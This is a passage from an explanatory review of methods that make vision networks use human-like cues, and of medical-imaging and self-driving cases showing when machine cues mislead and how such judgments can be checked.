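Repainting discourages one cue but doesn't tell the network which parts of a picture people use. Fel and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, supplied that information from the ClickMe maps of the regions that people consider important. Their method, harmonisation, adds a penalty to the usual training error:

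total error = labelling error + λ × (difference between the network's attribution map and the human map)

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose a picture has two regions, a cat's head and a watermark. The human map gives them 0.9 and 0.1, while the network's map gives them 0.4 and 0.6. If we measure the difference by adding the squared gaps, it is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. With λ at 1 and a labelling error of 0.20, the total is 0.70. If the network's map shifts to 0.8 and 0.2, the difference falls to 0.02 and the total to 0.22, even though the labelling error is unchanged. The actual method compares the maps at several levels of detail.

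Harmonised networks matched people's maps better without losing accuracy. Because the training penalised mismatches with those maps, the closer match is weak evidence of a wider change. But Linsley and colleagues also reported in 2023 that harmonised networks avoided the decline they had found in how well accurate networks predict monkey IT neurons, even though harmonisation used no brain recordings.

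Harmonisation can teach a network to ignore a watermark, but not to use a cat's outline rather than its fur, because the two lie in the same region of the image.

### Passing on human judgments of similarity

Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models choose the cat because they give more weight to background colour and texture (Lampinen and Greff, 2025, *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*). Lampinen, Greff and their co-workers at Google DeepMind and several research institutes published a method for correcting this in Nature in November 2025. An earlier version is Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*.

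The odd-one-out judgments in THINGS cover fewer than 2,000 pictures, so a large model trained directly on them soon memorises them and loses much of what it had learned before. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore worked in three steps.

They began by making a teacher. They took a large version of SigLIP, kept its weights fixed, and fitted only a small adjustment to its final representation:

new representation = W × old representation + b

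The adjustment uses a matrix W to stretch and mix the features and the numbers b to shift them. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted W and b to the estimated probability of each human choice, so the teacher also learned where people disagree. They penalized large changes to the features, which helped preserve fine distinctions. The teacher's agreement with human choices rose from 44 to 62 percent, close to the maximum of about 67 percent possible given how often people disagree.

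The researchers then used the teacher's judgments in place of people's. They used its representations to sort ImageNet's photographs into groups and drew ten million sets of three pictures, two from one group and one from another. For each set they recorded how likely the teacher was to choose each picture as the odd one out.

Finally, they trained other networks, the students, to give the same probabilities:

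student's error = mismatch with the teacher's probabilities + λ × (change in the student's weights)²

If the teacher gives the starfish an 80 percent chance of being the odd one out and the student gives it 20 percent, training moves the student's representations of the fox and the cat closer together. The second term keeps the student from losing too much of what it learned earlier.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained students with an ordinary SigLIP teacher that had not been trained on human judgments, so the difference between the last two columns below comes from the human data. The figures are the percentage of human choices in THINGS that each model matched, where guessing would give 33 percent.

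| Student network | Before | After copying the ordinary teacher | After copying the human-aligned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet labels | 35% | 47% | 60% |
| DINOv2, trained on pictures alone | 51% | 49% | 62% |
| SigLIP ViT-B, trained on pictures with text | 43% | 46% | 63% |

The label-trained network got about half of its improvement just from copying a stronger model. The other two needed the human judgments.

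The improvement carried over to new human judgments. In a collection called Levels, 473 people judged ImageNet pictures, including sets of three from quite different categories. On those sets, the student models' agreement with the most common human choice rose from 35–57 percent to 66–69 percent. A single person agreed with the majority of the others only 62 percent of the time. The models could do better because they had learned to predict typical choices, whereas each person has quirks. They were also more uncertain about the sets that took people longer to judge.

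Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested recognition, which the training on triplets had not directly targeted. They first had a simple classifier use each network's representations to learn new categories from one labelled picture each. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and picture collection. In a second test, the classifier learned "dog" from some breeds and had to recognise others, and accuracy rose for every network. On ordinary photographs chosen because machines tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

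The training also made the SigLIP students slightly worse on artificially degraded pictures and on artistic renditions such as sketches and sculptures. For the newer SigLIP 2, its effect on similar tests was negligible or harmful, so the method may help less with models that are already strong.

It is also unclear how much of the better recognition comes from the human data. The human-aligned teacher produced a student that was better at learning from a single picture than the other teacher's student in 80 of 110 cases, but the average advantage was small, so much of the gain may come from copying a strong model. However, on the test with new breeds, even the teacher improved when it trained on its own human-aligned judgments, which copying a stronger model can't explain.

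The method clearly changed which things the networks represent as alike. The label-trained network had placed lizards near some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background, and afterwards it placed lizards nearer to other animals. But the network might still recognise a lizard by its scaly texture before grouping it with the animals. The tests of odd-one-out choices and new categories don't set shape against texture, so they can't show whether the networks now use different cues to recognise things.

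### Starting with a baby's eyesight

Newborns see a blurred, washed-out world, and their vision improves over years. To train a network in a similar way, Lu and colleagues collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and used them to degrade the training pictures, heavily at first and then less and less. They called this schedule a developmental visual diet.

It has three parts. Blur imitates poor acuity and decreases with age. Colour fades in according to a simple mixture, where S rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood:

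picture shown = (1 − S) × grey version + S × colour version

To simulate sensitivity to contrast, the procedure uses a mathematical transform to split each picture into striped patterns of different widths. It deletes every pattern weaker than a threshold and rebuilds the picture from the rest. The threshold falls as the simulated child grows older, so fainter patterns gradually appear.

This method lets the finished network work on sharp pictures, unlike blurring at test time. Lu and colleagues tested it on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63 percent. One version of the diet raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65 percent. A second raised shape bias to 0.83 but was about 4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network. A third reached a shape bias of 0.90, which is within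 the human range.

The researchers chose these versions for their balance of shape bias and accuracy on a smaller collection, so their high shape bias is not independent evidence of success. The hidden shapes are a better test, and the results are good evidence that the third version's cues had changed. It named 36 percent of the shapes, compared with 9 percent for the ordinary network. It named the surrounding scene instead 20 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for most other models. It also beat several large chat models that are now old, including GPT-4o, which named 15 percent of the shapes.

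The version that gained accuracy named only 16 percent of the hidden shapes, about the same as CLIP. A network can therefore double its shape bias without losing accuracy and still be poor at finding a shape spread across a scene.

Lu and colleagues also trained networks with only some parts of the diet. Contrast alone raised shape bias to 0.73, and acuity alone to 0.41. In their explanation, strong patterns mostly carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones mostly carry texture, even when both are coarse. Blur removes fine detail but leaves weak coarse patterns in place. Networks that received the same degradations in shuffled order relied less on shape.

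The version with a shape bias of 0.83 was also about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on pictures with severe noise, blur or bad weather. Its resistance to blur is unsurprising because it had trained on blurred pictures, but it had not trained on rain or snow. Against one strong adversarial attack, its accuracy was 39 percent, compared with 11 percent for the ordinary network. Networks trained specifically on adversarial images did well against similar attacks but worse against some random noise, and training them took more than four times as much computing time.

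### Eight categories instead of a thousand

ImageNet's 1,000 labels require a network to tell dog breeds apart, which most people rarely need to do. *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) tests the effect of much broader labels.

The researchers took an existing network's representations of the ImageNet photographs and found the direction along which the pictures varied most. They split the pictures into two classes at the midpoint of this direction, then used a second direction to make four classes and a third to make eight. They then trained new networks from scratch on these labels and compared them with networks of the same design that had learned the usual 1,000 categories from the same pictures.

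Training on eight classes gave networks representations that resembled those in monkey IT and high-level human visual areas at least as closely as the usual training did. The eight-class network was clearly better at matching human similarity judgments, and it also outperformed much larger models, including CLIP and DINOv3. Networks trained on broad labels with about 1 percent of the pictures matched people's judgments better than a 1,000-category network trained on all of them. The result held for four network designs.

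These networks were not trained on the brain data or the similarity judgments, so this is real transfer. But human knowledge had probably entered through the labels. The most successful labels came from CLIP, which had learned from captions. Mehta and Bonner also made eight classes by hand, based on whether a thing is natural or artificial, small or large, and found indoors or outdoors. These worked nearly as well, but the researchers had picked those distinctions because they are known to organise human vision. Classes based on raw pixels, which mostly reflect properties such as brightness, worked poorly.

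The result counts against the argument that harder tasks make networks more human-like, because here an easier task did as well or better. It also conflicts with Muttenthaler and colleagues' explanation of why networks trained on ecoset usually matched human similarity judgments less well than networks trained on ImageNet. They attributed the difference mainly to ImageNet having more categories than ecoset's 565. Mehta and Bonner's comparison is better evidence about the number of categories, because their networks all trained on the same pictures, whereas ecoset and ImageNet contain different ones.

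Training a network on broad labels may make it group things more as humans do without changing the cues it uses to recognise them. It could separate animals from vehicles by fur and metal as easily as by outline. It also may not learn to tell a Chesapeake Bay retriever from a Labrador, since broad labels don't require it. Mehta and Bonner accept that recognising finer categories requires further learning, which they suggest could follow the broad training.

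### Letting the context decide

All these methods give each picture one fixed representation, but people judge similarity differently depending on the context. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) give the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model might choose the dog as the odd one out because the other two pictures show vehicles. When people also see a picture of a deer, they choose the canoe, because the deer draws their attention to the animals.

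Born and colleagues add a small network that uses the accompanying picture to decide how much each feature should count. In simplified form,

similarity of two pictures = sum over features of (weight set by the context × feature in picture 1 × feature in picture 2)

Suppose the only features are "animal" and "vehicle". The dog scores 1 and 0, the canoe 0 and 1, and the horse and cart 1 and 1. With both weights at 1, the horse and cart is equally similar to the dog and the canoe. If the deer raises the weight of "animal" to 2 and lowers that of "vehicle" to 0.5, the horse and cart's similarity to the dog becomes 2 and its similarity to the canoe 0.5, so the canoe is the odd one out.

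The researchers trained this system on people's choices of the two pictures most similar to a central one. It predicted such choices with up to 15 percent higher accuracy than a version that ignored the context. All six models they tried improved, including three that Muttenthaler and colleagues had already aligned with human judgments.

These gains are on new trials of the task the system was trained on, so they don't show that it would do better at other tasks. The underlying vision model stays the same, and only the comparison of its representations changes. Context-sensitive similarity therefore better describes how people compare things, but it gives no reason to think that the model now recognises a dog by different cues.

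### Seeing a scene from several places

People also learn about shape by moving around things. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested networks that learn from several pictures of each scene, taken from different positions. The networks learn to work out where the cameras were and how far away each visible point is, but they don't learn the names of objects.

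In the test, two pictures show the same object from different angles and a third shows a different object, which the viewer has to pick out. Some objects are familiar, such as chairs, and others are abstract shapes. An object's outline can change a lot with the viewpoint, so simply comparing outlines will often fail.

The network, called VGGT, had never trained on this task. Bonnen and colleagues gave it the pictures in pairs and measured its confidence in its depth estimates. Two views of the same object should fit together and give high confidence, so the picture whose pairings gave the lowest confidence counted as the network's choice of the odd one out. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect performance scores 100, VGGT scored 83 and people 79, which is not a significant difference. DINOv2, which supplies VGGT's first stage of processing, scored only 28.5 by itself.

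Much the same trials were also difficult for VGGT. People were right on 63 percent of trials in the group where VGGT's confidence was lowest and 92.5 percent in the group where it was highest. They also took about a second longer on trials that VGGT solved only in its late layers than on those it solved in its early layers. Once the researchers controlled for confidence, however, the correlation between layer and response time was weak (0.16).

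This is a strong case of carry-over, because the training used no human judgments and no examples of the task. But Bonnen and colleagues acknowledge that the match in timing may only mean that the same trials are hard for both people and VGGT, and a similar doubt applies to the match in errors. People move their eyes back and forth between the pictures, while VGGT processes each pair in a single pass. VGGT also learned from depth measurements that people never receive. Only VGGT reached the human level among the four multi-view networks tested, so training on several views isn't enough.

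### Does using human cues cost accuracy?

A machine limited to human cues could lose accurate cues that people lack. Several results are consistent with this. Crawford and colleagues' network lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy when it was trained to withstand adversarial alterations, and such training discourages the use of faint patterns. The versions of the visual diet that relied most on shape were less accurate than the one that kept more texture. Blurring pictures at test time also made the OpenCLIP model more human-like and less accurate.

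A fall in accuracy can have other causes, though. The network trained only on restyled pictures never saw normal ones. The diet's most shape-biased version aged by one month per round of training and its most accurate version by four, so the shape-biased version spent more rounds on each stage of poor vision. Both networks might have lost accuracy because they were trained less on sharp, ordinary photographs, whether or not texture was useful.

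Other results suggest that human guidance needn't reduce performance. Harmonised networks kept their accuracy, one version of the visual diet gained 2 percentage points, and most of Muttenthaler and colleagues' student models became better at learning new categories. But performance may hold up because these methods don't confine the network to human cues. The student models' training was designed to keep their weights close to the original ones, so they may have learned how people group things while still using whatever faint patterns they used before.

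Tests on everyday photographs are also unlikely to show everything a network loses when it is trained to use human cues. People labeled those photographs, or checked the labels, by looking at them, so cues that people can see are usually enough to get the answer right. The loss should be greater where the right answer comes from something other than human sight, such as a biopsy that shows whether a shadow on a scan was cancer. Researchers could train networks on such scans with and without human importance maps and compare their answers with the biopsy results. If the network trained with the maps missed cancers that the other one found, the maps probably kept it from using a helpful cue that people don't see.

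## When does a difference in cues make a judgment unsafe to rely on?

A cue that people don't see may help a network find cancers that doctors miss, or it may only reveal which hospital took the scan. So whether people can see a cue is a different question from whether the cue leads to the right answer where people use the system. Medical imaging offers a real case of each combination:

| | The cue leads to the right answer where people use the system | The cue misleads there |
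|---|---|---|
| People can see the cue | Fluid around the lungs on a chest X-ray | Side markers and arrows on chest X-rays, as a sign of COVID-19 |
| People can't see the cue, or don't notice it | Whatever differs between men's and women's retinas in photographs | Traces of the hospital that took a chest X-ray, as a sign of pneumonia |

The second question determines whether the judgment is reliable. The first affects how soon people are likely to notice when it isn't.

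A model's judgment about fluid around the lungs is easy to check, because radiologists look for the fluid too. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a vision-language model, on 666 chest X-rays. It detected the fluid at least about as well as three radiologists did. The test doesn't prove that the model relied on the fluid itself, but a radiologist who doubts one of its answers can check the X-ray.

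### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, tested whether networks trained to detect pneumonia at some hospitals also work at others. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai in New York, and a group in Indiana. About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of those from each of the other two.

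AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospital systems combined, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was also much lower when it was tested on each training system separately, at 0.733 for NIH and 0.805 for Mount Sinai.

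Much of the combined score probably came from telling the two hospital systems apart. Ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Suppose, for example, that hospital A supplies 90 percent of the X-rays with pneumonia and 20 percent of those without, and hospital B supplies the rest. A network gives every X-ray from A the same high score and every X-ray from B the same low score. In 72 percent of random pairs, the X-ray with pneumonia comes from A and the one without comes from B (0.9 × 0.8), so the network ranks them correctly. In another 26 percent, both come from the same hospital and tie, which counts as half. The AUC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85, although the network can't detect pneumonia.

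A network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from was right on over 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It partly used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but hiding the token would not have stopped it from recognising the system. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of about 36 of the 49 regions in each picture were each enough to identify the system with at least 95 percent certainty.

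To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the failure, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how they divided the pneumonia cases between NIH and Mount Sinai. The overall rate was always 5 percent. When both hospital systems had that rate, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from them and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new X-rays from the two systems and 0.641 on those from Indiana. The unequal rates thus raised the network's score in ordinary testing, which uses X-rays from the same systems, but lowered it elsewhere. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is consistent with the network having learned to use the hospital as a shortcut.

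Some of these cues were visible to people, but people can miss even an obvious cue if they have no reason to look for it. Another network told apart X-rays from Mount Sinai's emergency department and its inpatient wards without a mistake. The researchers noticed only after looking through the images that the departments used scanners from different makers, and that the emergency department's files had black and white reversed.

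A network may also exploit what doctors already knew when they ordered the X-ray. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) used earlier medical notes to compare patients with similar histories. Words such as "clavicle" and "rib" in those notes helped to predict a fracture label on a later X-ray. Models did worse in these comparisons, especially when the researchers matched patients directly. Even a model that used only signs of disease might do somewhat worse, because similar patients may be harder to tell apart. The paper also cites a 2019 result in which a network for detecting hip fractures did no better than chance once researchers controlled for factors such as the type of scanner.

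### Markings that anyone can see

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease accurately on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks to find out what the networks relied on. Like the earlier teams, they took X-rays of infected and uninfected people from different sources. The 408 X-rays of infected people came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and the 112,120 X-rays of uninfected people came from the NIH collection. Any consistent difference between the sources would therefore predict the label perfectly, even if it had nothing to do with the disease.

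The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, the edges of the picture, and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues swapped these side markers between X-rays of infected and uninfected people. A marker typical of the infected group raised the networks' estimate of how likely a patient was to have COVID-19, and swapping markers had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulder region to the top of the picture also raised the estimate, because patients' positions differed between the sources.

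People can see a cue in a picture without knowing that a network relies on it. A radiologist can see a side marker and knows that it has nothing to do with infection. Yet teams reported the networks' accuracy as a success even though the markers were visible.

Testing at another hospital doesn't expose every shortcut either. Patients with and without COVID-19 were positioned differently in the Spanish X-rays, in similar ways to the training X-rays, so part of the performance that remained there may also have come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but they directly measured only the half of the performance that was lost at the new hospital.

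Later studies found subtler shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* (2023) reports that sharpness and contrast differed between infected and uninfected patients' X-rays in one public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability of a deep learning model*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) saw a COVID-19 network's AUC fall from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, though the fall alone doesn't identify the cause. A review one year into the pandemic had found a lack of clinically viable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) named shortcuts as a major reason. It offers software that checks a collection for such problems before anyone trains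 a network on it.

### Something in the retina

Doctors had not thought that a photograph of the retina showed whether the patient was a man or a woman. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients, and the networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in each of two test groups. One was 12,026 people in a British health study, mostly white and without diabetes. The other was 999 patients of an American eye-screening service, mostly Hispanic and diabetic, whose clinics used several kinds of camera.

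The cue therefore works in quite different populations. But the networks had trained on other patients from the same two sources, so this was a weaker test than the one Zech and colleagues ran in Indiana.

Attribution maps for predictions of sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. This narrows down where the cue is but doesn't identify it. The maps also came from smaller networks trained for the purpose, and the main network may have used a different cue.

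People can rely on this cue without understanding it because each patient's sex is on record, so the researchers could check every answer. They could also check a more useful prediction, whether a patient would have a serious heart problem within five years. The network's AUC for this was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for a standard European risk calculator, though the test group had only 150 such events. Researchers have since used retinal photographs to predict other measures, such as body composition and creatinine, which doctors measure to assess the kidneys, according to *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024).

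Whether people can see a cue depends on both the kind of picture and what the cue reveals. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found that sex can be identified almost perfectly from one medical network's representations of chest X-rays. But radiologists tested by Yang and colleagues could also judge sex fairly well from chest X-rays.

### Race in X-rays

Radiologists can't normally tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays from three collections, one network design identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. It still scored 0.96 to 0.98 when the researchers trained it on one collection and tested it on another.

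They then tried to find the cue. Body-mass index alone predicted race hardly better than chance (AUC 0.55), and the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Clipping the brightest parts of the picture, which removes information about bone density, left the AUC at 0.94 to 0.96. Removing any one-ninth of the picture made little difference. Networks could still predict race from pictures that kept only fine detail, which radiologists could no longer recognize as X-rays. The version published in 2022, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, also rules out body-mass index and breast density as the main explanation.

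This cue belongs in more than one cell of the table because it reliably indicates a patient's race but could mislead a judgment about whether the patient is ill. Banerjee and colleagues showed that a network trained only to detect disease also carried information about race. They warn that if the network used that information to misdiagnose Black patients, a radiologist could not discover this from the X-rays. When Yang and colleagues asked three radiologists to judge race from 480 X-rays, the radiologists did only slightly better than guessing.

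CheXzero gives some reason for concern. It wrongly classified ill patients as healthy more often when they were female, young or Black, and the gaps between groups were larger than in radiologists' judgments. But *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) stresses that a network that can learn to identify race doesn't necessarily use race in its diagnoses. It also cites evidence that part of the racial information comes from how staff take the X-ray, such as the direction they take it from.

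For one kind of heart scan, researchers have partly located the cue. *An investigation into the causes of race bias in artificial intelligence–based cine cardiac magnetic resonance segmentation* (2025) found that networks predicting race relied mainly on areas outside the heart, and that cropping the images tightly around the heart cut their accuracy almost to chance. Using cropped images to train networks that outline the heart reduced the racial gap in their performance but did not remove it.

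In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) examined how race affects the results of 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model had a significant racial gap in AUC. But a model reports a finding only when its score reaches a threshold, and when the same threshold was used for everyone, false alarm rates differed between racial groups. The difference was significant for 107 models at one hospital (median 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding) and for 54 at the other (median 6).

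Both results can hold because adding the same amount to every score in a group doesn't change the ranking within it. Suppose two healthy patients in one group score 0.30 and 0.40, and two ill patients score 0.60 and 0.70. In a second group, the four corresponding scores are each 0.15 higher. The ill patients rank above the healthy ones in both groups, but with a threshold of 0.50, the healthy patient who scores 0.55 in the second group is wrongly flagged as ill.

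The scores could shift in this way if the model used race as a cue, if the patients' health really differed between groups, or if staff X-rayed the groups differently. The gap also appeared in models built on a network with random weights, so it doesn't depend on what the network learned in earlier training. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before they retrain a model, though they did not test a correction.

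Askari and Golnari provide more direct evidence that demographic information can affect diagnoses. They removed the information about sex, race and age that a simple classifier could extract from a network's representations, then trained new diagnostic models on what was left. With one network, ill patients under 40 were originally misclassified as healthy 16.7 percentage points more often than those in the largest age group. Removing the information cut this gap to 5.4 points. The gap between Black and white patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but that drop could be due to chance, so the evidence is stronger for age than for race.

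### Why unfamiliar cues carry extra risk

People who know which cue a system relies on can often predict when it will fail. A radiologist who looks for fluid around the lungs knows that a badly exposed X-ray may hide it. But Zech and colleagues' results suggest that a hospital's pneumonia network could become unreliable if the hospital replaces its scanners or compresses its files differently. The hospital may have no reason to suspect a problem if doctors can read the new X-rays as easily as the old ones.

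A system that relies on unfamiliar cues can also make mistakes that no person would make, and adversarial examples are an extreme case. No radiologist would change a diagnosis of COVID-19 because someone had swapped the side marker on the X-ray. Zech and colleagues describe a more dangerous possibility. Doctors often treat pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by putting a tube into the chest, and many X-rays of the condition in the NIH collection show the tube. A network could therefore learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It might then do well on stored X-rays from many hospitals but miss emergency patients who don't have a tube yet.

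This network could overlook a large collapse, whereas people mostly overlook small ones, so a doctor who double-checked only the subtle cases would not catch its mistakes. *Navigating the Spectrum*, a 2024 comparison of AI software with radiologists in clinical settings, lists chest tubes and oxygen hoses among things such software might wrongly associate with disease, but presents this as a possibility rather than an established cause.

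The risk grows if many systems rely on the same cue. If three networks each miss 10 percent of pneumonia cases and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same case only 0.1 percent of the time. If they share a misleading cue, they could all miss nearly the same 10 percent, and their agreement would wrongly reassure a doctor.

Lotfinia and colleagues' results are good evidence that failures can be widespread. Their 117 models were built on nine networks with different designs and training, and 299 further models showed the same pattern. But all the models were taught to diagnose in the same way, from similar labelled X-rays, and the problem may arise there. The results are also error rates for whole groups, so they don't show whether the models fail on the same patients. DeGrave and colleagues found that much simpler networks lost as much performance on new X-rays as their main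 network did. A hospital that buys two products trained on the same public collection therefore can't assume they give independent opinions.

### Cars in fog and sun glare

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after a car using it struck and killed a pedestrian. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* explains that FSD relies only on cameras. The widely available version requires a driver to stay in control. In March 2026, NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis, its highest level of investigation. It covers about 3.2 million cars and centres on nine crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

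The NHTSA report quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* supports part of a perceptual explanation. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect that conditions had impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In some crashes, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla updated the warning system after the pedestrian's death, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

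Other parts of the explanation are only suspected. NHTSA believes it may have missed some such crashes because gaps in Tesla's data made them hard to identify. It had not yet decided whether the system has a defect that requires a recall. In July 2026, it was still asking Tesla for records, including an internal document about radar, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026).

These findings also don't show that the cars relied on cues that people ignore, since fog and glare hide the road from people too. But a person in thick fog usually knows that they can't see and can slow down, whereas FSD failed to detect that its cameras were impaired.

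### Human cues also fail

A car that copies human vision will also struggle in conditions where human vision fails. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended removing radar from the company's cars by arguing that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. He also said that radar had begun to add more noise than useful information. A poorly weighted extra cue can lower accuracy, but glare and fog have little effect on radar, and other developers, including Waymo, add laser sensors to their cars, as TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe* notes.

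Doctors' cues can fail in the same way. The 2022 paper *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs and clinical data* examined 38 X-rays of patients with laboratory-confirmed COVID-19, all of which radiologists had originally marked as normal. A network flagged 17 of them, while most of the radiologists in the study found no sign of the disease.

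The network may have picked up early signs that people can't see. Given what DeGrave and colleagues found, it may also have used a shortcut. We can't tell from the 17 flagged X-rays, and a network that raised many false alarms could have flagged them too. But the network detected COVID-19 better overall than the human readers in the study, so it probably didn't succeed on these X-rays just by flagging more patients. A network limited to the cues radiologists use would probably have missed most of these cases.

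Training can also pass human mistakes on to a machine. The pneumonia labels Zech and colleagues used came from radiologists' reports. A network that reproduced those labels perfectly would miss every case the radiologists had missed, and a test against the same labels would count each miss as a correct answer. Labels from a laboratory test or a biopsy avoid this problem.

Human-like cues make a network's mistakes easier to anticipate, but may make the network less useful as a second reader of medical scans. If it misses disease in the same patients as the radiologist, it can't catch those mistakes, while a network that uses other reliable cues might.

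## How can a judgment be checked when people do not see its cues?

When a network flags a scan on which the radiologist sees nothing, looking harder may not help. The hospital can still check how often the network has been right, compare its answers with people's, or examine its internal activity. It can also try to teach radiologists the cue.

### Track record

A blind test can check a network's judgments whether or not anyone knows the cues it uses. Testers show the network cases whose answers they know from another source, such as a biopsy, and count its mistakes. The US Supreme Court accepted this kind of evidence for detection dogs without asking what the dogs smelled.

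The strength of the evidence depends on the number of cases. A network that makes no mistakes on 300 chest X-rays could still have an error rate of 1 percent, because a network with that rate has about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 cases without a mistake. Rare conditions need separate tests. If only three of the 300 X-rays show a collapsed lung without a chest tube, a network that recognises half of such cases will get all three right one time in eight.

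Distribution shift, a change in the mix of images a network sees, weakens even a long record of accuracy, because measured accuracy is an average over a particular mix. Suppose a network is right on 95 percent of X-rays from an old type of scanner and 60 percent of those from a new type, and 95 percent of the test X-rays came from the old type. Its test score is about 93 percent. If the hospital then replaces all its old scanners with the new type, accuracy falls to 60 percent, although the network hasn't changed. A hospital that doesn't know which cues the network relies on has to treat any change in equipment, staff or patients as a possible threat to accuracy.

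Continued testing partly makes up for this. Suppose follow-up establishes the right answer for 100 randomly chosen patients a month. After the change of scanner, the number of mistakes would jump from about 7 to about 40, so the hospital would notice the problem without knowing its cause. The warning would still come too late for the first patients. The sample also has to be random, because if doctors follow up only the patients the network flags, they will never find out about the cancers it missed.

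### Comparison with a human judge

Suppose a radiologist and a network each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90 percent of the time. Both are wrong on 1 percent of cases if their errors are independent (0.1 × 0.1), and on 10 percent if they err on the same cases.

Most real pairs fall in between. With an error consistency (κ) of 0.3, roughly what Imagen reached with people, the radiologist and the network agree on 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.18 = 87.4 percent of cases and disagree on 12.6 percent. Because they are equally accurate, the network is wrong in half of the disagreements, or 6.3 percent of all cases. It is wrong on 10 percent overall, so both are wrong on the remaining 3.7 percent.

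| κ | Both wrong | They disagree | Share of the network's errors that a disagreement reveals | Chance that a shared answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 12.6% | 63% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Mistakes are easier to catch when two judges make different errors, but a disagreement helps only if someone can settle it. If each judge is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are right in 81 percent of cases and they disagree in 18 percent. If the hospital settles disagreements by tossing a coin, it gets half of those right, for a total of 90 percent, the same as either judge alone. Settling them with a biopsy that always gave the right answer would raise the total to 99 percent. Using a third independent judge who is also 90 percent accurate would raise it to 97.2 percent.

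The radiologist often can't settle the matter by taking another look. If they still see nothing, the network may be wrong, or it may have used a cue that people can't see.

The comparison also becomes less useful as the machine improves. Suppose the network is right 99 percent of the time and the radiologist 90 percent, with independent errors. They disagree on 10.8 percent of cases, and the network is right in about 92 percent of those. A radiologist who overruled it whenever they disagreed would mostly introduce mistakes.

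### Experiments with human–machine teams

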